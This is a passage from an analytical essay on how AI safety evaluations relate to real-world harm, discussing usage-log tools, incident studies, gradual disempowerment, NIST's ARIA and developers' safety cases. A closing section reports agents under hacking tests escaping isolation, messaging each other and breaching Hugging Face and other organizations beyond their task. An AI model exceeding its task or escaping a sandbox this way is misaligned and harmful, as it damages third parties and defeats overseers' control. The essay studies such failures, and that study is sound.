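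The average applicant gets the same number of wrongful rejections in both cases, and each employer sees the same 5% error rate. A test of the model could reveal that rate, but the harm also depends on how many employers bought the model. Real cases would probably fall between these extremes, since different companies' models learn from similar data and share some mistakes.

### Economic data and forecasts

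Economists can estimate some effects before they happen. Anthropic's *Scenarios for our Economic Future* is a model of the US economy in 2030 that treats each job as a bundle of tasks, which AI might leave unchanged, speed up or take over. Users enter how capable and how widely used they expect AI to be. In scenarios with growth of up to about twice the normal rate, unemployment stays within its historical range. In scenarios with growth faster than any in economic history, knowledge workers' wages and job prospects suffer. The results depend on users' expectations, and the model can't test whether those expectations are right.

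Estimates of this kind can also change a lot when their assumptions change. Anthropic had calculated that widespread use of AI could add 1.8 percentage points a year to US labour productivity growth. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half*, the company reduced this to between 1.0 and 1.2 points after allowing for tasks at which its Claude models fail. It reduced the estimate again, to between 0.6 and 0.8 points, when it also allowed for essential parts of jobs that AI can't speed up.

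Data from workplaces that already use AI heavily avoid some of this guesswork. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, report that their own company has been hiring for a smaller share of junior technical positions. By August 2026, its interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour employees worked. Following the same employees over time, they found that output rose as people adopted new AI tools.

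Comparing people with themselves rules out the possibility that better workers adopted the tools first, but not the effect of other changes during the same period, such as employees gaining experience. The hiring figures are harder to interpret, because a fast-growing company might want more senior staff for reasons unrelated to AI. Anthropic also makes the technology and has unusual employees, so its experience may be a poor guide to what will happen at a hospital or a law firm.

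### What usage logs show

Developers' conversation logs are a more direct record of how people use AI. Having staff read them would invade users' privacy, and there are too many for any human team to read. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that Anthropic built to address both problems.

Clio uses a language model to summarize each conversation, leaving out private details. It groups similar summaries, and a model writes a title and description for each group. It discards groups that come from too few accounts, and a model checks the remaining descriptions for private information. Analysts see only the groups, such as one about managing traffic flow. In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations whose topics the researchers knew, Clio assigned 94% to the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Analyzing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

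Clio can find harm that isn't visible in any single conversation. It once identified a large group of conversations in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single request broke Anthropic's rules, but staff investigated and found a coordinated spam operation. For this kind of safety work, Anthropic drops the minimum group size and lets a few authorized staff trace results back to accounts, so users have less privacy than in the published research.

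Clio can't show what happens after a conversation ends. It would record that a patient asked about chest pain, but not whether they went to hospital. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that it covers only one company's users and can't prove that a pattern of behaviour is absent. It identifies patterns across many conversations, so it isn't useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse.

Anthropic uses the same approach in its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude for work. The reports distinguish automation, in which the user hands over most or all of a task, from augmentation, in which the user keeps control and works with the model. In data from one week in August 2025, about 40% of queries from Claude's consumer app were automation, compared with 70% of those sent through the API, according to *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026). The overall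 share of automation therefore depends on what proportion of queries come through the API. It would be 46% if a fifth did and 64% if four fifths did.

The sample affects other results too. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) found that people in countries with heavier use of Claude tended to work with it more collaboratively, even after allowing for differences in the tasks they gave it. The analysis left out countries with fewer than 200 observations because their figures were too uncertain, so it provides the least information about places where few people use Claude. The March edition (Anthropic, 2026) covered a single week, which coincided with the release of a new model. People may use a new model differently at first than they do a month later.

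Many of the measurements also come from a language model. For the January edition, Anthropic (2026) asked Claude questions about anonymized transcripts, including how complex each task was and whether Claude had succeeded. If Claude tends to overrate its own work, the estimated success rate will be too high, and so will any productivity forecast that uses it.

In its June edition, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that it had lacked information about Claude's effects outside user sessions, and reported the first results of a survey meant to help. Business Standard's *35% of Claude users see AI doing most of their work* reports that, among 9,700 users surveyed, those who delegated the most tasks to AI were the most optimistic about their job security and pay. They may be right, but a survey of Claude users leaves out people who lost work to AI and never used it. Users can also misjudge how AI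 affects them. METR's programmers thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down, which is another reason not to rely on such answers alone.

### Incidents involving children

Researchers can instead start from the harm, gathering reported incidents and asking what went wrong in each. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (October 2026), Jiao, Chen and colleagues analysed 1,331 incidents in which AI harmed a child or could plausibly have done so. They took the cases from three public databases, which mostly draw on news reports, lawsuits and regulators' announcements. For each incident, they recorded the main harm to the child, any wider harm to society, and one "primary failure", meaning whatever went wrong closest to the harm.

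| Primary failure | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| How organizations deployed or governed the AI | 779 | 58.5% |
| Misuse | 297 | 22.3% |
| The model's own behaviour or other technical faults | 196 | 14.7% |
| Privacy and data handling | 59 | 4.4% |

Jiao and colleagues conclude that testing models is necessary but isn't enough to anticipate the most common ways AI harms children in documented cases. This is the weak form of the sociotechnical critique, and they illustrate it with three cases that they trace in detail.

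In Almendralejo, Spain, in 2023, students used an app to turn ordinary photos of female classmates into fake nude images, which circulated around the school. The girls had never used the app, so protections for its users could not have helped them. In 2024, a 14-year-old in the US died by suicide after forming an attachment to a companion chatbot over several months. Jiao and colleagues point out that such a relationship can become dangerous without any single message breaking a safety rule. In 2025, a weapons detector at a high school near Baltimore misidentified a student's bag of chips as a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student.

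The table depends heavily on the rule of recording the failure closest to the harm. Jiao and colleagues classify the Spanish case as malicious use, although they think the best place to prevent it was the image generator, which could have refused to make the pictures. They classify the Baltimore case as a technical failure, although they blame its severity on the lack of a human check before police responded. Recording the point where each harm was easiest to prevent would move both cases to other rows.

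Two researchers classified the incidents independently, then settled their differences. On a sample of 150, their agreement about failures was 0.67 on a scale where 1 is perfect, which is only enough for tentative conclusions. They disagreed most over whether an organization had broken a social norm or a regulation, and whether misuse was malicious or merely improper. The table combines the two categories in each pair into one row, so its totals are probably more reliable than the score suggests.

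More seriously, Jiao and colleagues did not record which company supplied the AI, so they can't match any incident to a model's test results. The study therefore doesn't show that the models involved had passed their benchmarks, although its title implies they had. The collection also includes recommendation algorithms, voice assistants and self-driving cars, which developers' dangerous-capability evaluations were never meant to cover.

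Databases of public reports also favour sudden, shocking events. Jiao and colleagues found 316 incidents of sexualization and 79 of addiction or compulsive use, but warn against concluding that sexualization is the more common harm. Compulsive use builds up in private and rarely makes the news. The databases don't record how many children were using AI, so the rise in reported incidents after 2022 can't show that it became more dangerous per user.

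### Structural risk and gradual disempowerment

Some AI safety researchers have also argued for looking beyond the model. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe (2019) argued that people usually sort AI's dangers into misuse and accidents, so they look for a person who did something wrong or a system that malfunctioned. They proposed a third category, structural risk, for the ways technology changes the situation in which everyone acts.

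Nuclear deterrence is one of the critics' examples. A country is safer from attack if its enemies know that some of its missiles would survive to strike back. If AI made it possible to locate all of those missiles, each side might feel pressure to strike first in a crisis. This could happen even if the software worked perfectly and nobody misused it. A test could measure how well the software finds missile submarines, but the danger also depends on what each government believes about the other.

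Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because they need people. Companies need workers, who are also customers. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. If AI replaces people in these roles, institutions will have less reason to serve them.

Kulveit and colleagues worry that a government living on taxes from AI companies would behave like their closest precedent, the "rentier state", which gets its income from oil or similar resources and so depends less on its citizens' taxes and consent. Competition makes the change hard to refuse, since a company that insists on human oversight may lose to one that doesn't. Remedies such as state support for people who have lost their jobs could also make things worse, because those people would come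 to rely on a government that no longer depends on them.

Kulveit and colleagues write that society could drift away from human interests even if every AI system successfully pursues the goals it was given. They conclude that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions isn't enough. A company could run every test in the 2023 blueprint by Shevlane and colleagues, including those for alignment, and get clean results while this drift continued.

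The argument is plausible but hard to test. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of economic output, the proportion of major company decisions made mainly by AI, and how much popular culture people still create. They acknowledge that many of the systems they worry about lack an external reference point for judging how well those systems serve people. Usage logs provide only partial evidence. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) describes screening conversations for signs of disempowerment, such as an AI endorsing conspiracy theories or confidently judging what the user should value. Screening could reveal chatbots distorting people's judgement, but a government could stop needing its citizens even if there were nothing wrong with any conversation.

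Wilmers and colleagues found that even Anthropic's non-technical employees would need half the working week to read everything their Claude agents produced. This is a small piece of evidence for one step in the argument, Kulveit and colleagues' prediction that AI will do more work than people can closely oversee. It doesn't show that people lose influence as a result, since managers have never read everything their staff write.

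These safety researchers agree with much of the AI ethics literature that institutions and incentives can cause harm even when the technology works as intended. Critics in AI ethics generally worry about companies and governments using AI to control other people. Kulveit and colleagues accept that concern but add that people could end up handing power to the AI systems themselves, with nobody in charge.

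Social scientists also object to accounts of how gradual disempowerment would happen. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, calls such scenarios technologically deterministic, because in them technology drives events and society mostly reacts. Feedback only makes matters worse, and society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He expects people to interpret what is happening, organize and fight over it, which could slow or reverse the trend. The expectation of very powerful AI could also cause serious conflict before anyone builds it, just as a rumour can cause a run on a healthy bank.

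Jedlička is right that the scenario contains little politics, but Kulveit and colleagues do consider opposition. They argue that strikes, taxes and protests will lose their force as institutions stop needing the people behind them. So they and Jedlička disagree mainly about whether people will organize while they still have leverage. One of Kulveit and colleagues' examples, the tobacco industry's use of its wealth to influence policy and culture, supports both sides. The industry delayed regulation for decades, but many governments eventually restricted smoking.

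### Testing as a political choice

Evaluators can't test for every harm, so somebody has to decide which ones are worth measuring. Weidinger and colleagues argue that evaluation therefore involves value judgements at every stage. Evaluators choose a harm, then something measurable to represent it, then a score that counts as good enough. Each choice favours some people's concerns over others'.

Choices about what to test can also persist after the original reasons for them no longer apply. Two benchmarks from 2018, Winogender and Winobias, were designed to test whether software could work out whom a pronoun refers to without relying on stereotypes about men's and women's jobs. Weidinger and colleagues describe how developers began using them as general tests of bias in language models, and how tests of image generators then also concentrated on gender and occupation. Religion, disability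 and social class got much less attention. This could happen without anyone deciding that they mattered less, because reusing a test was quicker than designing a new one.

In their 2023 *Science* editorial *AI safety on whose terms?*, the philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson argued that technical experts should not decide alone which risks count and whose values a safe AI should reflect. The same year, the research institute Data & Society argued in *AI Red-Teaming Is Not a One-Stop Solution to AI Harms* that red teaming works best when testers know what sort of failure they are looking for, and that it can't settle which failures matter to the public. The institute wanted red teaming to accompany impact assessments, outside audits and public consultation.

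*‘Safety Washing’ at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), an opinion piece by the Dutch research programme AlgoSoc, is much more hostile. It criticises the summit that the British government held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The piece contends that billionaires paid for policy fellows who steered the British and American governments towards focusing on hypothetical catastrophes, and that groups already harmed by AI were not invited to the summit. It adds that licensing the most advanced models would help large companies protect their secrets, and that testing these models will do nothing for real safety.

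The piece compares AI testing to the Peanut Corporation of America, whose chief executive had staff retest contaminated peanuts until they got a negative result. Nine people died. If a test misses contamination one time in five, five attempts will produce at least one negative result about two times in three. An AI developer could also repeat a safety test and report only the best score. But the comparison supports taking the tests out of the company's hands. The peanut tests did detect salmonella, and people died because the man who received the results had a reason to ignore them.

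The objections about funding and guest lists help explain why governments took up one set of risks, but they don't show that those risks are imaginary. The piece's claim that the real dangers of advanced models have nothing to do with their capabilities was already debatable in 2023, and it is much harder to defend now that Anthropic's Mythos has found thousands of security flaws in widely used software. The complaint about who was left out is stronger, because even a well-founded test for cyberattacks takes time and money that could go to addressing another harm.

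Inviting more people to take part does not always solve the problem. Weidinger and colleagues warn that participation takes up people's time, and that checking how well an AI works for a minority group can involve collecting sensitive data about its members. Some communities may reasonably prefer to be left out.

### Why rare disasters need specialists

Safety researchers can reply that a purely democratic or evidence-led agenda would neglect rare disasters. Suppose AI creates a one in 1,000 chance each year of a pandemic that kills ten million people. That is an average of 10,000 deaths a year, but there is a 99% chance that an incident database would contain no such pandemic after ten years. Usage logs might contain one relevant conversation among billions, and Tamkin and colleagues say Clio is bad at finding such rare cases.

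Future victims of a pandemic can't complain, sue or talk to journalists, as people harmed by AI today can. Hardly anyone would worry about such events without a group dedicated to them. The work also needs specialist knowledge, since only people who understand laboratory work can say which step stops an amateur from making a virus. Some of the details are too dangerous to publish, which limits how much the public can take part.

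This is a good argument for having dangerous-capability evaluations and for letting specialists design them, but it doesn't establish how much of the available effort those evaluations should get. The one in 1,000 figure is invented, and real estimates would come largely from the same specialists, who may overestimate the dangers they study. A virologist can judge whether a model would help someone grow a pathogen, but has no special authority to decide whether preventing that matters more than preventing deepfake abuse in schools. The public could help make that decision without seeing dangerous details.

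Some extreme risks also fall outside the expertise of specialists in biology or computer security. Kulveit and colleagues call for economists, political scientists, sociologists and anthropologists, because the catastrophe they describe would come from institutions. A safety team of only engineers would struggle to notice it.

### Causes, timing and control

Even if everyone agreed on which harms to study, it would be hard to prove that AI caused them. Suppose visits to clinics fall by 5% after the medical chatbot launches. The cause could be the chatbot, but it could also be a mild flu season or longer waiting times.

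A staged release can help isolate the chatbot's effect. If the company launches in one region six months before another, and visits fall by 5% in the first and 3% in the second, the chatbot probably accounts for about two percentage points of the drop. This assumes that visits would otherwise have changed equally in both regions, and the comparison is no longer possible once everyone has the chatbot. Weidinger and colleagues add that some effects are hard to trace even in hindsight, such as the long-suspected link between social media and teenage eating disorders.

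The evidence also tends to arrive late. Weidinger and colleagues describe this as Collingridge's dilemma, in which early evaluation can do more to change a technology but later evaluation is more accurate. They think the dilemma is less severe for software, which companies can update after release. An update can fix a chatbot's tone, but it won't reopen a closed clinic or bring back its doctors. Kulveit and colleagues have the most reason to worry about delay, since they fear that people could lose the power to correct the mistake.

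Even late evidence can be useful to regulators. A finding that people put off seeing a doctor after talking to a chatbot could influence the rules for all medical chatbots.

The strongest objection comes from developers, who say they can't control the outcome. Suppose one company has 30% of the market for medical chatbots and withdraws its product because clinics are closing. If nine in ten of its users switch to a competitor, total use falls by only 3% and the clinics still close. By contrast, if only one developer's model can help with a dangerous step in making a pathogen, that developer can prevent the help by withholding the model, at least until competitors catch up.

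This is a good reason not to treat systemic effects like capability thresholds in a developer's release rule. Developers are still responsible for preventing the harms they control. For example, the maker of a companion chatbot can decide whether the chatbot talks to children as a romantic partner, whatever its competitors do. Jiao and colleagues want such features off by default for minors, with age checks that don't depend on users stating their own age.

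Other harms will be tested for only if someone with authority over the whole market decides to do it. In the hiring example, each of the ten employers would see an ordinary 5% error rate, and the model's developer might not know that its customers were rejecting the same people. A regulator could find out by comparing the ten employers' decisions, but only if it had the power to demand them.

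## How safety organizations responded

Developers, independent evaluators and government bodies have mostly accepted in writing that a model's test scores aren't enough to establish how much harm it will do. Some have acted on this by studying users, monitoring their products after release, or arguing that a product is safe in a specific setting. But most developers have declined to address effects on whole societies, and the thresholds that trigger their safeguards are still based on what a model can do. Changes that match the critics' advice may have had other causes, because safety teams had their own reasons to run trials with novices or look for misuse.

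### Agreement in writing

The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* agrees most clearly with the critique. In it, Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", in which pre-release test results don't reliably predict how useful or risky an AI system will be in the real world. They conclude that understanding the risk in practice requires looking at real deployments, including how different users interact with a system and what happens as a result. They cite a study of more than 300,000 real interactions in a medical setting, in which models with strong benchmark scores still gave clinically unsafe or ambiguous answers.

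Part of the gap has little to do with context. Many benchmarks don't measure the ability they are meant to measure, for example because a model can use shortcuts to answer multiple-choice questions. Models have also become more likely to tell a test from real use. Better tests could reduce both problems without studies of users.

Several critics helped produce the document. Shalaleh Rismani, whose team found no research tracing a technical measure to a harm that users experienced, was a core writer. Sayash Kapoor and Raymond Douglas, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, were in the writing group with Charlotte Stix of Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour. Arvind Narayanan, Alondra Nelson and John McDermid were senior advisers. Roel Dobbe, who had criticized the first edition for leaving users out of its definition of a system, was an informal reviewer. The critique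 therefore probably influenced the text, although the contributor list doesn't show who was responsible for which passage.

Bengio and colleagues endorse the idea of an evaluation gap but make no policy recommendations, so their endorsement commits nobody to act. They still describe general-purpose AI systems as software, so Dobbe's objection stands. They also narrowed their subject to "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. The new edition leaves bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, which the 2025 edition covered, to other bodies such as a United Nations scientific panel. It keeps chapters on jobs and human autonomy, so the new scope doesn't exclude social effects in general, but a harm now qualifies partly because of what the best models can do.

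Google DeepMind had made a similar concession in a letter answering questions from the British government. The letter, *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023), states that the impacts of AI systems are best understood in a given context of use, and that nobody should rely on evaluations as a failsafe. Most of it nevertheless concerns safeguards for models. One reason it gives is that some tests in real settings, such as a laboratory or a product with live customers, face legal and other obstacles.

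### Google DeepMind's tests of Gemini

Six months later, in *Holistic Safety and Responsibility Evaluations of Advanced AI Models*, Weidinger, Barnhart and colleagues (2024) described how the company had tested Gemini Ultra, then its most capable model. They concede that current methods often assess the technology in isolation and ignore the human and social factors that affect whether harm occurs.

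Laura Weidinger and several colleagues at Google DeepMind had written the three-layer framework of 2023, and as insiders they could change the company's procedures in ways that outside critics could not. For instance, their team adopted the framework's separation of development tests from assurance tests. Before the first Gemini release, a council of senior staff met to learn what the assurance tests measured so that they could interpret the results.

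Because records of previous releases suggested that users would ask about medical topics, jobs and current affairs, the testers also paid particular attention to those answers. This is an easy way to bring the deployment context into a model test. A company could do the same for the medical chatbot by collecting the questions patients type, including the vague and misspelled ones, and testing the next model on them.

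Most of the testing of Gemini Ultra still examined the model's behaviour. Testers often used fixed, automatically scored benchmarks, and software trained to imitate human raters did much of the rating. Human raters also held adversarial conversations, adapting to the model's replies. Weidinger and colleagues say their account focuses mainly on core models, while other teams test products with selected users, check them in particular countries and languages before launch, and monitor feedback.

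Google's 2024 account presents studies of users and society as methods the company was adding to its toolkit. It reports no results from such a study of Gemini Ultra and describes no release decision that such a study changed. The account is therefore good evidence that the critique changed how the company tested models, but weaker evidence that it extended testing beyond the models themselves.

### NIST's three levels of testing

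An American government programme followed the framework more closely. In May 2024 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurement methods and technical standards, launched Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI, or ARIA. Industrial Cyber's *NIST launches ARIA program to assess societal impacts, ensure trustworthy AI systems* quotes a promise to look at AI "beyond the model" and at what happens when people use it in realistic settings. NIST's *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024) cites the 2023 DeepMind framework and sets out three levels of testing:

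- Model testing uses prewritten prompts to check that an application does what its maker claims.
- In red teaming, people try to make the application break its rules.
- In field testing, people use the application for ordinary tasks.

In NIST's programme, model testing and red teaming both mostly examine the capability layer, field testing corresponds to the human interaction layer, and nothing corresponds to the systemic impact layer. NIST has said the programme might later expand to broader effects, such as those on the workforce, if it has the resources.

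Amironesei, Godil and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, report the results of a pilot in which five organizations submitted seven applications built on language models. The pilot used three harmless tasks as substitutes for more serious ones. The first was to discuss a television series without revealing its plot, which stood in for protecting private or dangerous information. The second was to plan meals around a person's diet. The third was to help plan a trip, which tested whether the application stated falsehoods confidently.

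Annotators read 508 conversations, and testers filled in questionnaires. NIST combined both groups' answers into a score from 0 to 10 for how far an application fell short of what its users needed, with higher scores meaning more risk. The report gives one example for each task.

| Level | Trip planning | Television | Meal planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
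| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| Overall | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |

The columns come from different applications and tasks, so only the differences within each column are meaningful. The trip planner looked almost faultless on prewritten prompts but did worse when people used it. The meal planner did badly on prewritten prompts, which included questions about nut allergies, coeliac disease and raw meat, but much better with field testers. A company relying on model testing alone would have been too confident about the trip planner and too worried about the meal planner.

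Part of the difference could come from the scoring, because field test scores include the testers' own opinions and model test scores don't. However, the pattern remains when only the annotators' judgements count, with the trip planner's score rising from 0.72 in model testing to 3.06 in field testing and the meal planner's falling from 6.30 to 3.56. Three examples are too few to show how often the levels give conflicting results.

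The pilot also suggests how to combine results from different levels, a question the three-layer framework left open. In all three examples, the overall score equals the worst of the three levels' scores. This rule is cautious because a good result at one level can't hide a bad result at another. But adding a test can never improve the score, and the level with the hardest questions will tend to determine it. NIST (2025) plans to explore weighting measurements differently.

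Field testing in the pilot still differed from real use. NIST asked people to suppose they wanted to plan a meal or a trip, then to rate how likely they were to cook the meal or take the trip, but nobody checked whether they did. Testers also gave the meal planner a lower risk score in field testing than annotators did (2.03 compared with 3.56), perhaps because users don't always notice when a recipe breaks one of their own rules.

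ARIA has not become a routine check on new models. According to GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*, it doesn't certify applications or give them a pass or fail. On 18 September 2026, NIST published a manual for organizations that want to plan their own evaluations of this kind. The programme's resource page, NIST's *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI*, lists documents only for the pilot round. ARIA is the most faithful public version of the critics' approach, and it has therefore produced a method and a small demonstration but doesn't yet influence which models companies release.

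### Trials with people and monitoring after release

Developers and the British government's AI institute have also adopted trials with people. Anthropic measures how much its models help novices plan a biological attack, Google DeepMind has studied manipulation, and the institute worked with Oxford researchers on the persuasion experiments. METR, best known for measuring what AI agents can do alone, ran the trials of programmers.

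The novice trials resemble what the critics asked for, but they probably arose more from the developers' own threat analysis. A developer worried that a model will help an amateur make a pathogen has an obvious reason to test amateurs with the model. Anthropic also uses these trials when it judges whether a model has crossed the company's biological threshold. Studies of trust, dependence or misunderstanding among ordinary users are rarely tied to a comparable threshold.

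Monitoring after release is similarly ambiguous. In an early comparison of three developers' policies, METR found that all three provided for evaluations both before and after deployment. But those evaluations were designed to bring out a model's full capabilities. If the developer of the medical model repeated its pathogen test six months after release with a better scaffold, it would learn whether the model's ability had grown, but not whether patients were putting off seeing a doctor.

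Companies monitor some real-world effects. Anthropic analyses its usage logs, and Google DeepMind described paying outsiders to report security flaws and scanning social media and news for emerging threats. Google DeepMind also gave an example of tracking a model's influence on society, a count of over a million people using its database of protein structures. That example concerns benefits, and a company has an obvious incentive to collect such figures even without the critique.

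Outsiders still can't tell how well monitoring works. Bengio and colleagues find that limited incident reporting makes it hard to judge how much developers' risk management reduces harm and how consistently developers apply it. They add that China, the European Union and the United States have begun to introduce measures to produce more evidence, such as incident reporting and whistleblower protections. These measures could matter more than voluntary monitoring because they would let people without a commercial interest see what went wrong.

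### Safety cases and risk reports

Safety cases are closer than any test to how safety engineers think. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties each case to a given context, so writing one requires describing that context. AI developers borrowed safety cases from industries where failures kill people, so the practice did not come from the recent critique, though both draw on the same engineering tradition.

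A safety case written by a model's developer can leave out much of the context in which the model is used. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy, but the proposal does not cover companies that build products on those systems. In the medical example, the company that knows the clinic, the nurse and the patients would not have to make a safety case.

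Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes two kinds of safety case for misuse. The first relies on the inability argument, that the system lacks dangerous abilities. The second is for systems that have those abilities, and relies on a red team attacking the safeguards. The red team has advantages that compensate for the extra effort a real attacker might make. For example, it might know exactly how the safeguards work or face weaker ones.

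The second kind examines an AI system with its filters and monitoring instead of a bare model, which is a real step toward what the critics want. But Shah and colleagues acknowledge that researchers don't yet know how to convert its results into an overall level of risk. If the red team needs 40 hours on average to extract a dangerous answer, the company knows how hard the safeguards are to beat, but the danger also depends on how many people would spend 40 hours trying and what they could do with the answer.

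Neither kind of case covers the organization running the AI. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) examines the company's safety case for an internally used model and concludes that organizational drift is one route to harm. Staff could come to rely too heavily on a model, which could weaken the company's safety checks, and a later model could then exploit that weakness. This could happen without the first model doing anything malicious, and testing either model might not reveal the problem.

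The reviewers reached this conclusion by analysis and did not observe such drift at Google DeepMind. Carlucci and colleagues reached a conclusion that agrees with it by applying safety engineering methods to an imaginary AI company. The two studies appear to share an author, so their findings are not fully independent.

Anthropic went further in making written reports part of its policy. Its rewritten Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in February 2026, relies on safety roadmaps and risk reports. A report can cover safeguards, staff and uses together, whereas a threshold only shows that a score is too high. The rewrite also weakened the link between danger and action. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if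 it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Anthropic now considers facts outside the model when deciding whether to pause, as it would under the critics' approach. But the fact it considers is its competitors' position, which makes a pause less likely. The change supports an earlier worry that the three-layer framework, by replacing a simple threshold with a broader judgement, gives a developer more information but also more freedom not to pause.

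### Why thresholds still measure capability

Developers have kept capability thresholds while adding other evidence. OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to explain how its practices fit new laws in California and the EU. OpenAI (2026) stated that its Preparedness Framework, which sets levels of dangerous capability, remained the foundation for managing the most serious risks.

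Shah and colleagues describe how Google DeepMind usually gets from a threat to a threshold. They consider only threats of severe harm, meaning incidents consequential enough to significantly harm humanity. Forecasts of when a model will reach a threshold give staff time to prepare safeguards.

The reason for acting on capability is that developers can't wait for a catastrophe before deciding how to prevent it. This is a strong objection to using incident records or usage logs to trigger safeguards against severe harm, since both are only available once a model is in use. It is a weaker objection to trials with people, which are slow but can take place before release.

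Many of the safeguards operate outside the model. They include monitoring for misuse, restricting dangerous abilities to approved users, protecting the model from theft, and using AI to repair weaknesses in critical infrastructure before attackers find them. Google DeepMind therefore accepts Narayanan and Kapoor's advice about where to place many of its defences, but disagrees that a capability score is the wrong thing to measure. This position is consistent because a developer can use a capability score to decide that more protection is needed, then provide much of that protection outside the model.

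The weak point of capability thresholds is that a model scoring just below one gets no extra safeguards for that danger, even though it could still do harm where defences are unusually poor or where someone combines it with another tool. A developer can reduce this problem by setting thresholds well below the dangerous level, but some harmless models will then get extra safeguards too.

### Mistakes and structural risks

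The clearest refusal concerns harms that nobody intends. Shah and colleagues divide the dangers of advanced AI into four areas:

- misuse, where a user wants to cause harm
- misalignment, where the AI knowingly acts against its developer's wishes
- mistakes, where the AI causes harm without knowing it
- structural risks, where harm arises from many people, organizations or AI systems interacting, and no single one of them could have prevented it by acting differently

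They concentrate on the first two and place the others outside the scope of their plan.

Their example of a mistake is an AI agent that runs a power grid, doesn't know that a transmission line needs maintenance, and overloads it. They expect ordinary safety engineering to prevent severe harm of this kind, as it has done with human error, and recommend measures such as releasing AI in stages and keeping it out of situations with extreme stakes. They also admit that disasters from human error look rare partly because they set a very high threshold for severe harm, which the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes would probably not have met.

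Safety engineers could welcome the confidence in their methods but object to how Shah and colleagues apply it. Those methods work because someone analyses the whole system in operation, and for the power grid the operator would have to do this. The operator may know little about how the agent tends to fail, and the agent's developer may know little about the grid. Leaving mistakes to normal engineering is reasonable only if the developer gives the operator the information it needs.

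Shah and colleagues set aside structural risks on the grounds that each one needs its own solution, and that many require new norms or institutions that a developer can't create. The same argument applies to the previous section's example of a company that withdraws its medical chatbot while its competitors keep theirs. Because the paper defines structural risks as harms that changing one person or system would not have prevented, it is almost true by definition that a single developer can't solve them. Allan Dafoe, who helped introduce the idea of structural risk in 2019, is a co-author of the paper, so the omission doesn't come from unfamiliarity with the problem.

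A developer can still collect evidence about a harm it can't prevent alone. If Google knew that people in one region had stopped visiting clinics after its chatbot arrived, it could tell the health ministry, even if withdrawing the chatbot would achieve little. Shah and colleagues instead offer regulators the ability to align models to whatever target the authorities choose. That would help a government that already knows what to require, but not one trying to find out whether there is a problem.

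### Narrower public mandates

In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. This was a political choice about which harms a public body should prioritize, and it went against critics who wanted a broader agenda.

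The institute still looked beyond models in isolation after its change of name. In 2026, it and its Oxford partners published the experiments that compared AI with debaters and canvassers. An organization can accept the critics' methods while rejecting their list of harms. It can also test for harms on that list without adopting the methods, since many benchmarks for bias examine only a model's output. Critics often ask for both changes together, which makes it easy to mistake progress on one for progress on the other.

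European law puts its main testing duties for general-purpose AI on model developers. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, and a voluntary Code of Practice describes how they can comply. Model evaluation under the Code can include uplift studies with people, and the Code also expects monitoring after release, but the unit of assessment is a model. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written partly to fit the Code, likewise applies its risk assessment to covered models that OpenAI has released and, in some cases, to models it uses internally.

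The AI Act is further from the three-layer framework than its vocabulary suggests. Bengio and colleagues point out that the Act uses "systemic risk" for large-scale harm from general-purpose models, whereas they, like the DeepMind researchers in 2023, apply the term to the effects of widespread use across society. A developer could therefore meet its duties on systemic risk by testing whether its model helps with weapons and cyberattacks, without studying whether clinics close because of its chatbot.

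The Act regulates high-risk uses of AI separately, so it is reasonable that its rules for models don't cover every clinic or employer. But the two sets of rules leave a gap, because a harm that comes from ten employers using the same model isn't visible in a test of the model or an inspection of any one employer.

### Agents that broke out of their tests

In the summer of 2026, capability tests themselves caused harm. Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face's systems. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organizations during misconfigured evaluations going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency.

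Nobody had asked the agents to attack these organizations, and no customer was involved. The attacks had causes both in the models and in their surroundings.

| Cause | Where it lay | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The agents were able to break into real systems | Model | The breaches succeeded |
| The agents went beyond their task | Model, and partly the design of the test | METR thought that the Hugging Face attack was mainly an attempt to understand how the test's scoring worked |
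| The agents could reach outside systems | Configuration | Isolation failed at OpenAI, and Anthropic's evaluations were misconfigured |
| Nobody stopped the attack in time | Oversight | OpenAI linked the attack to its agents on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it |

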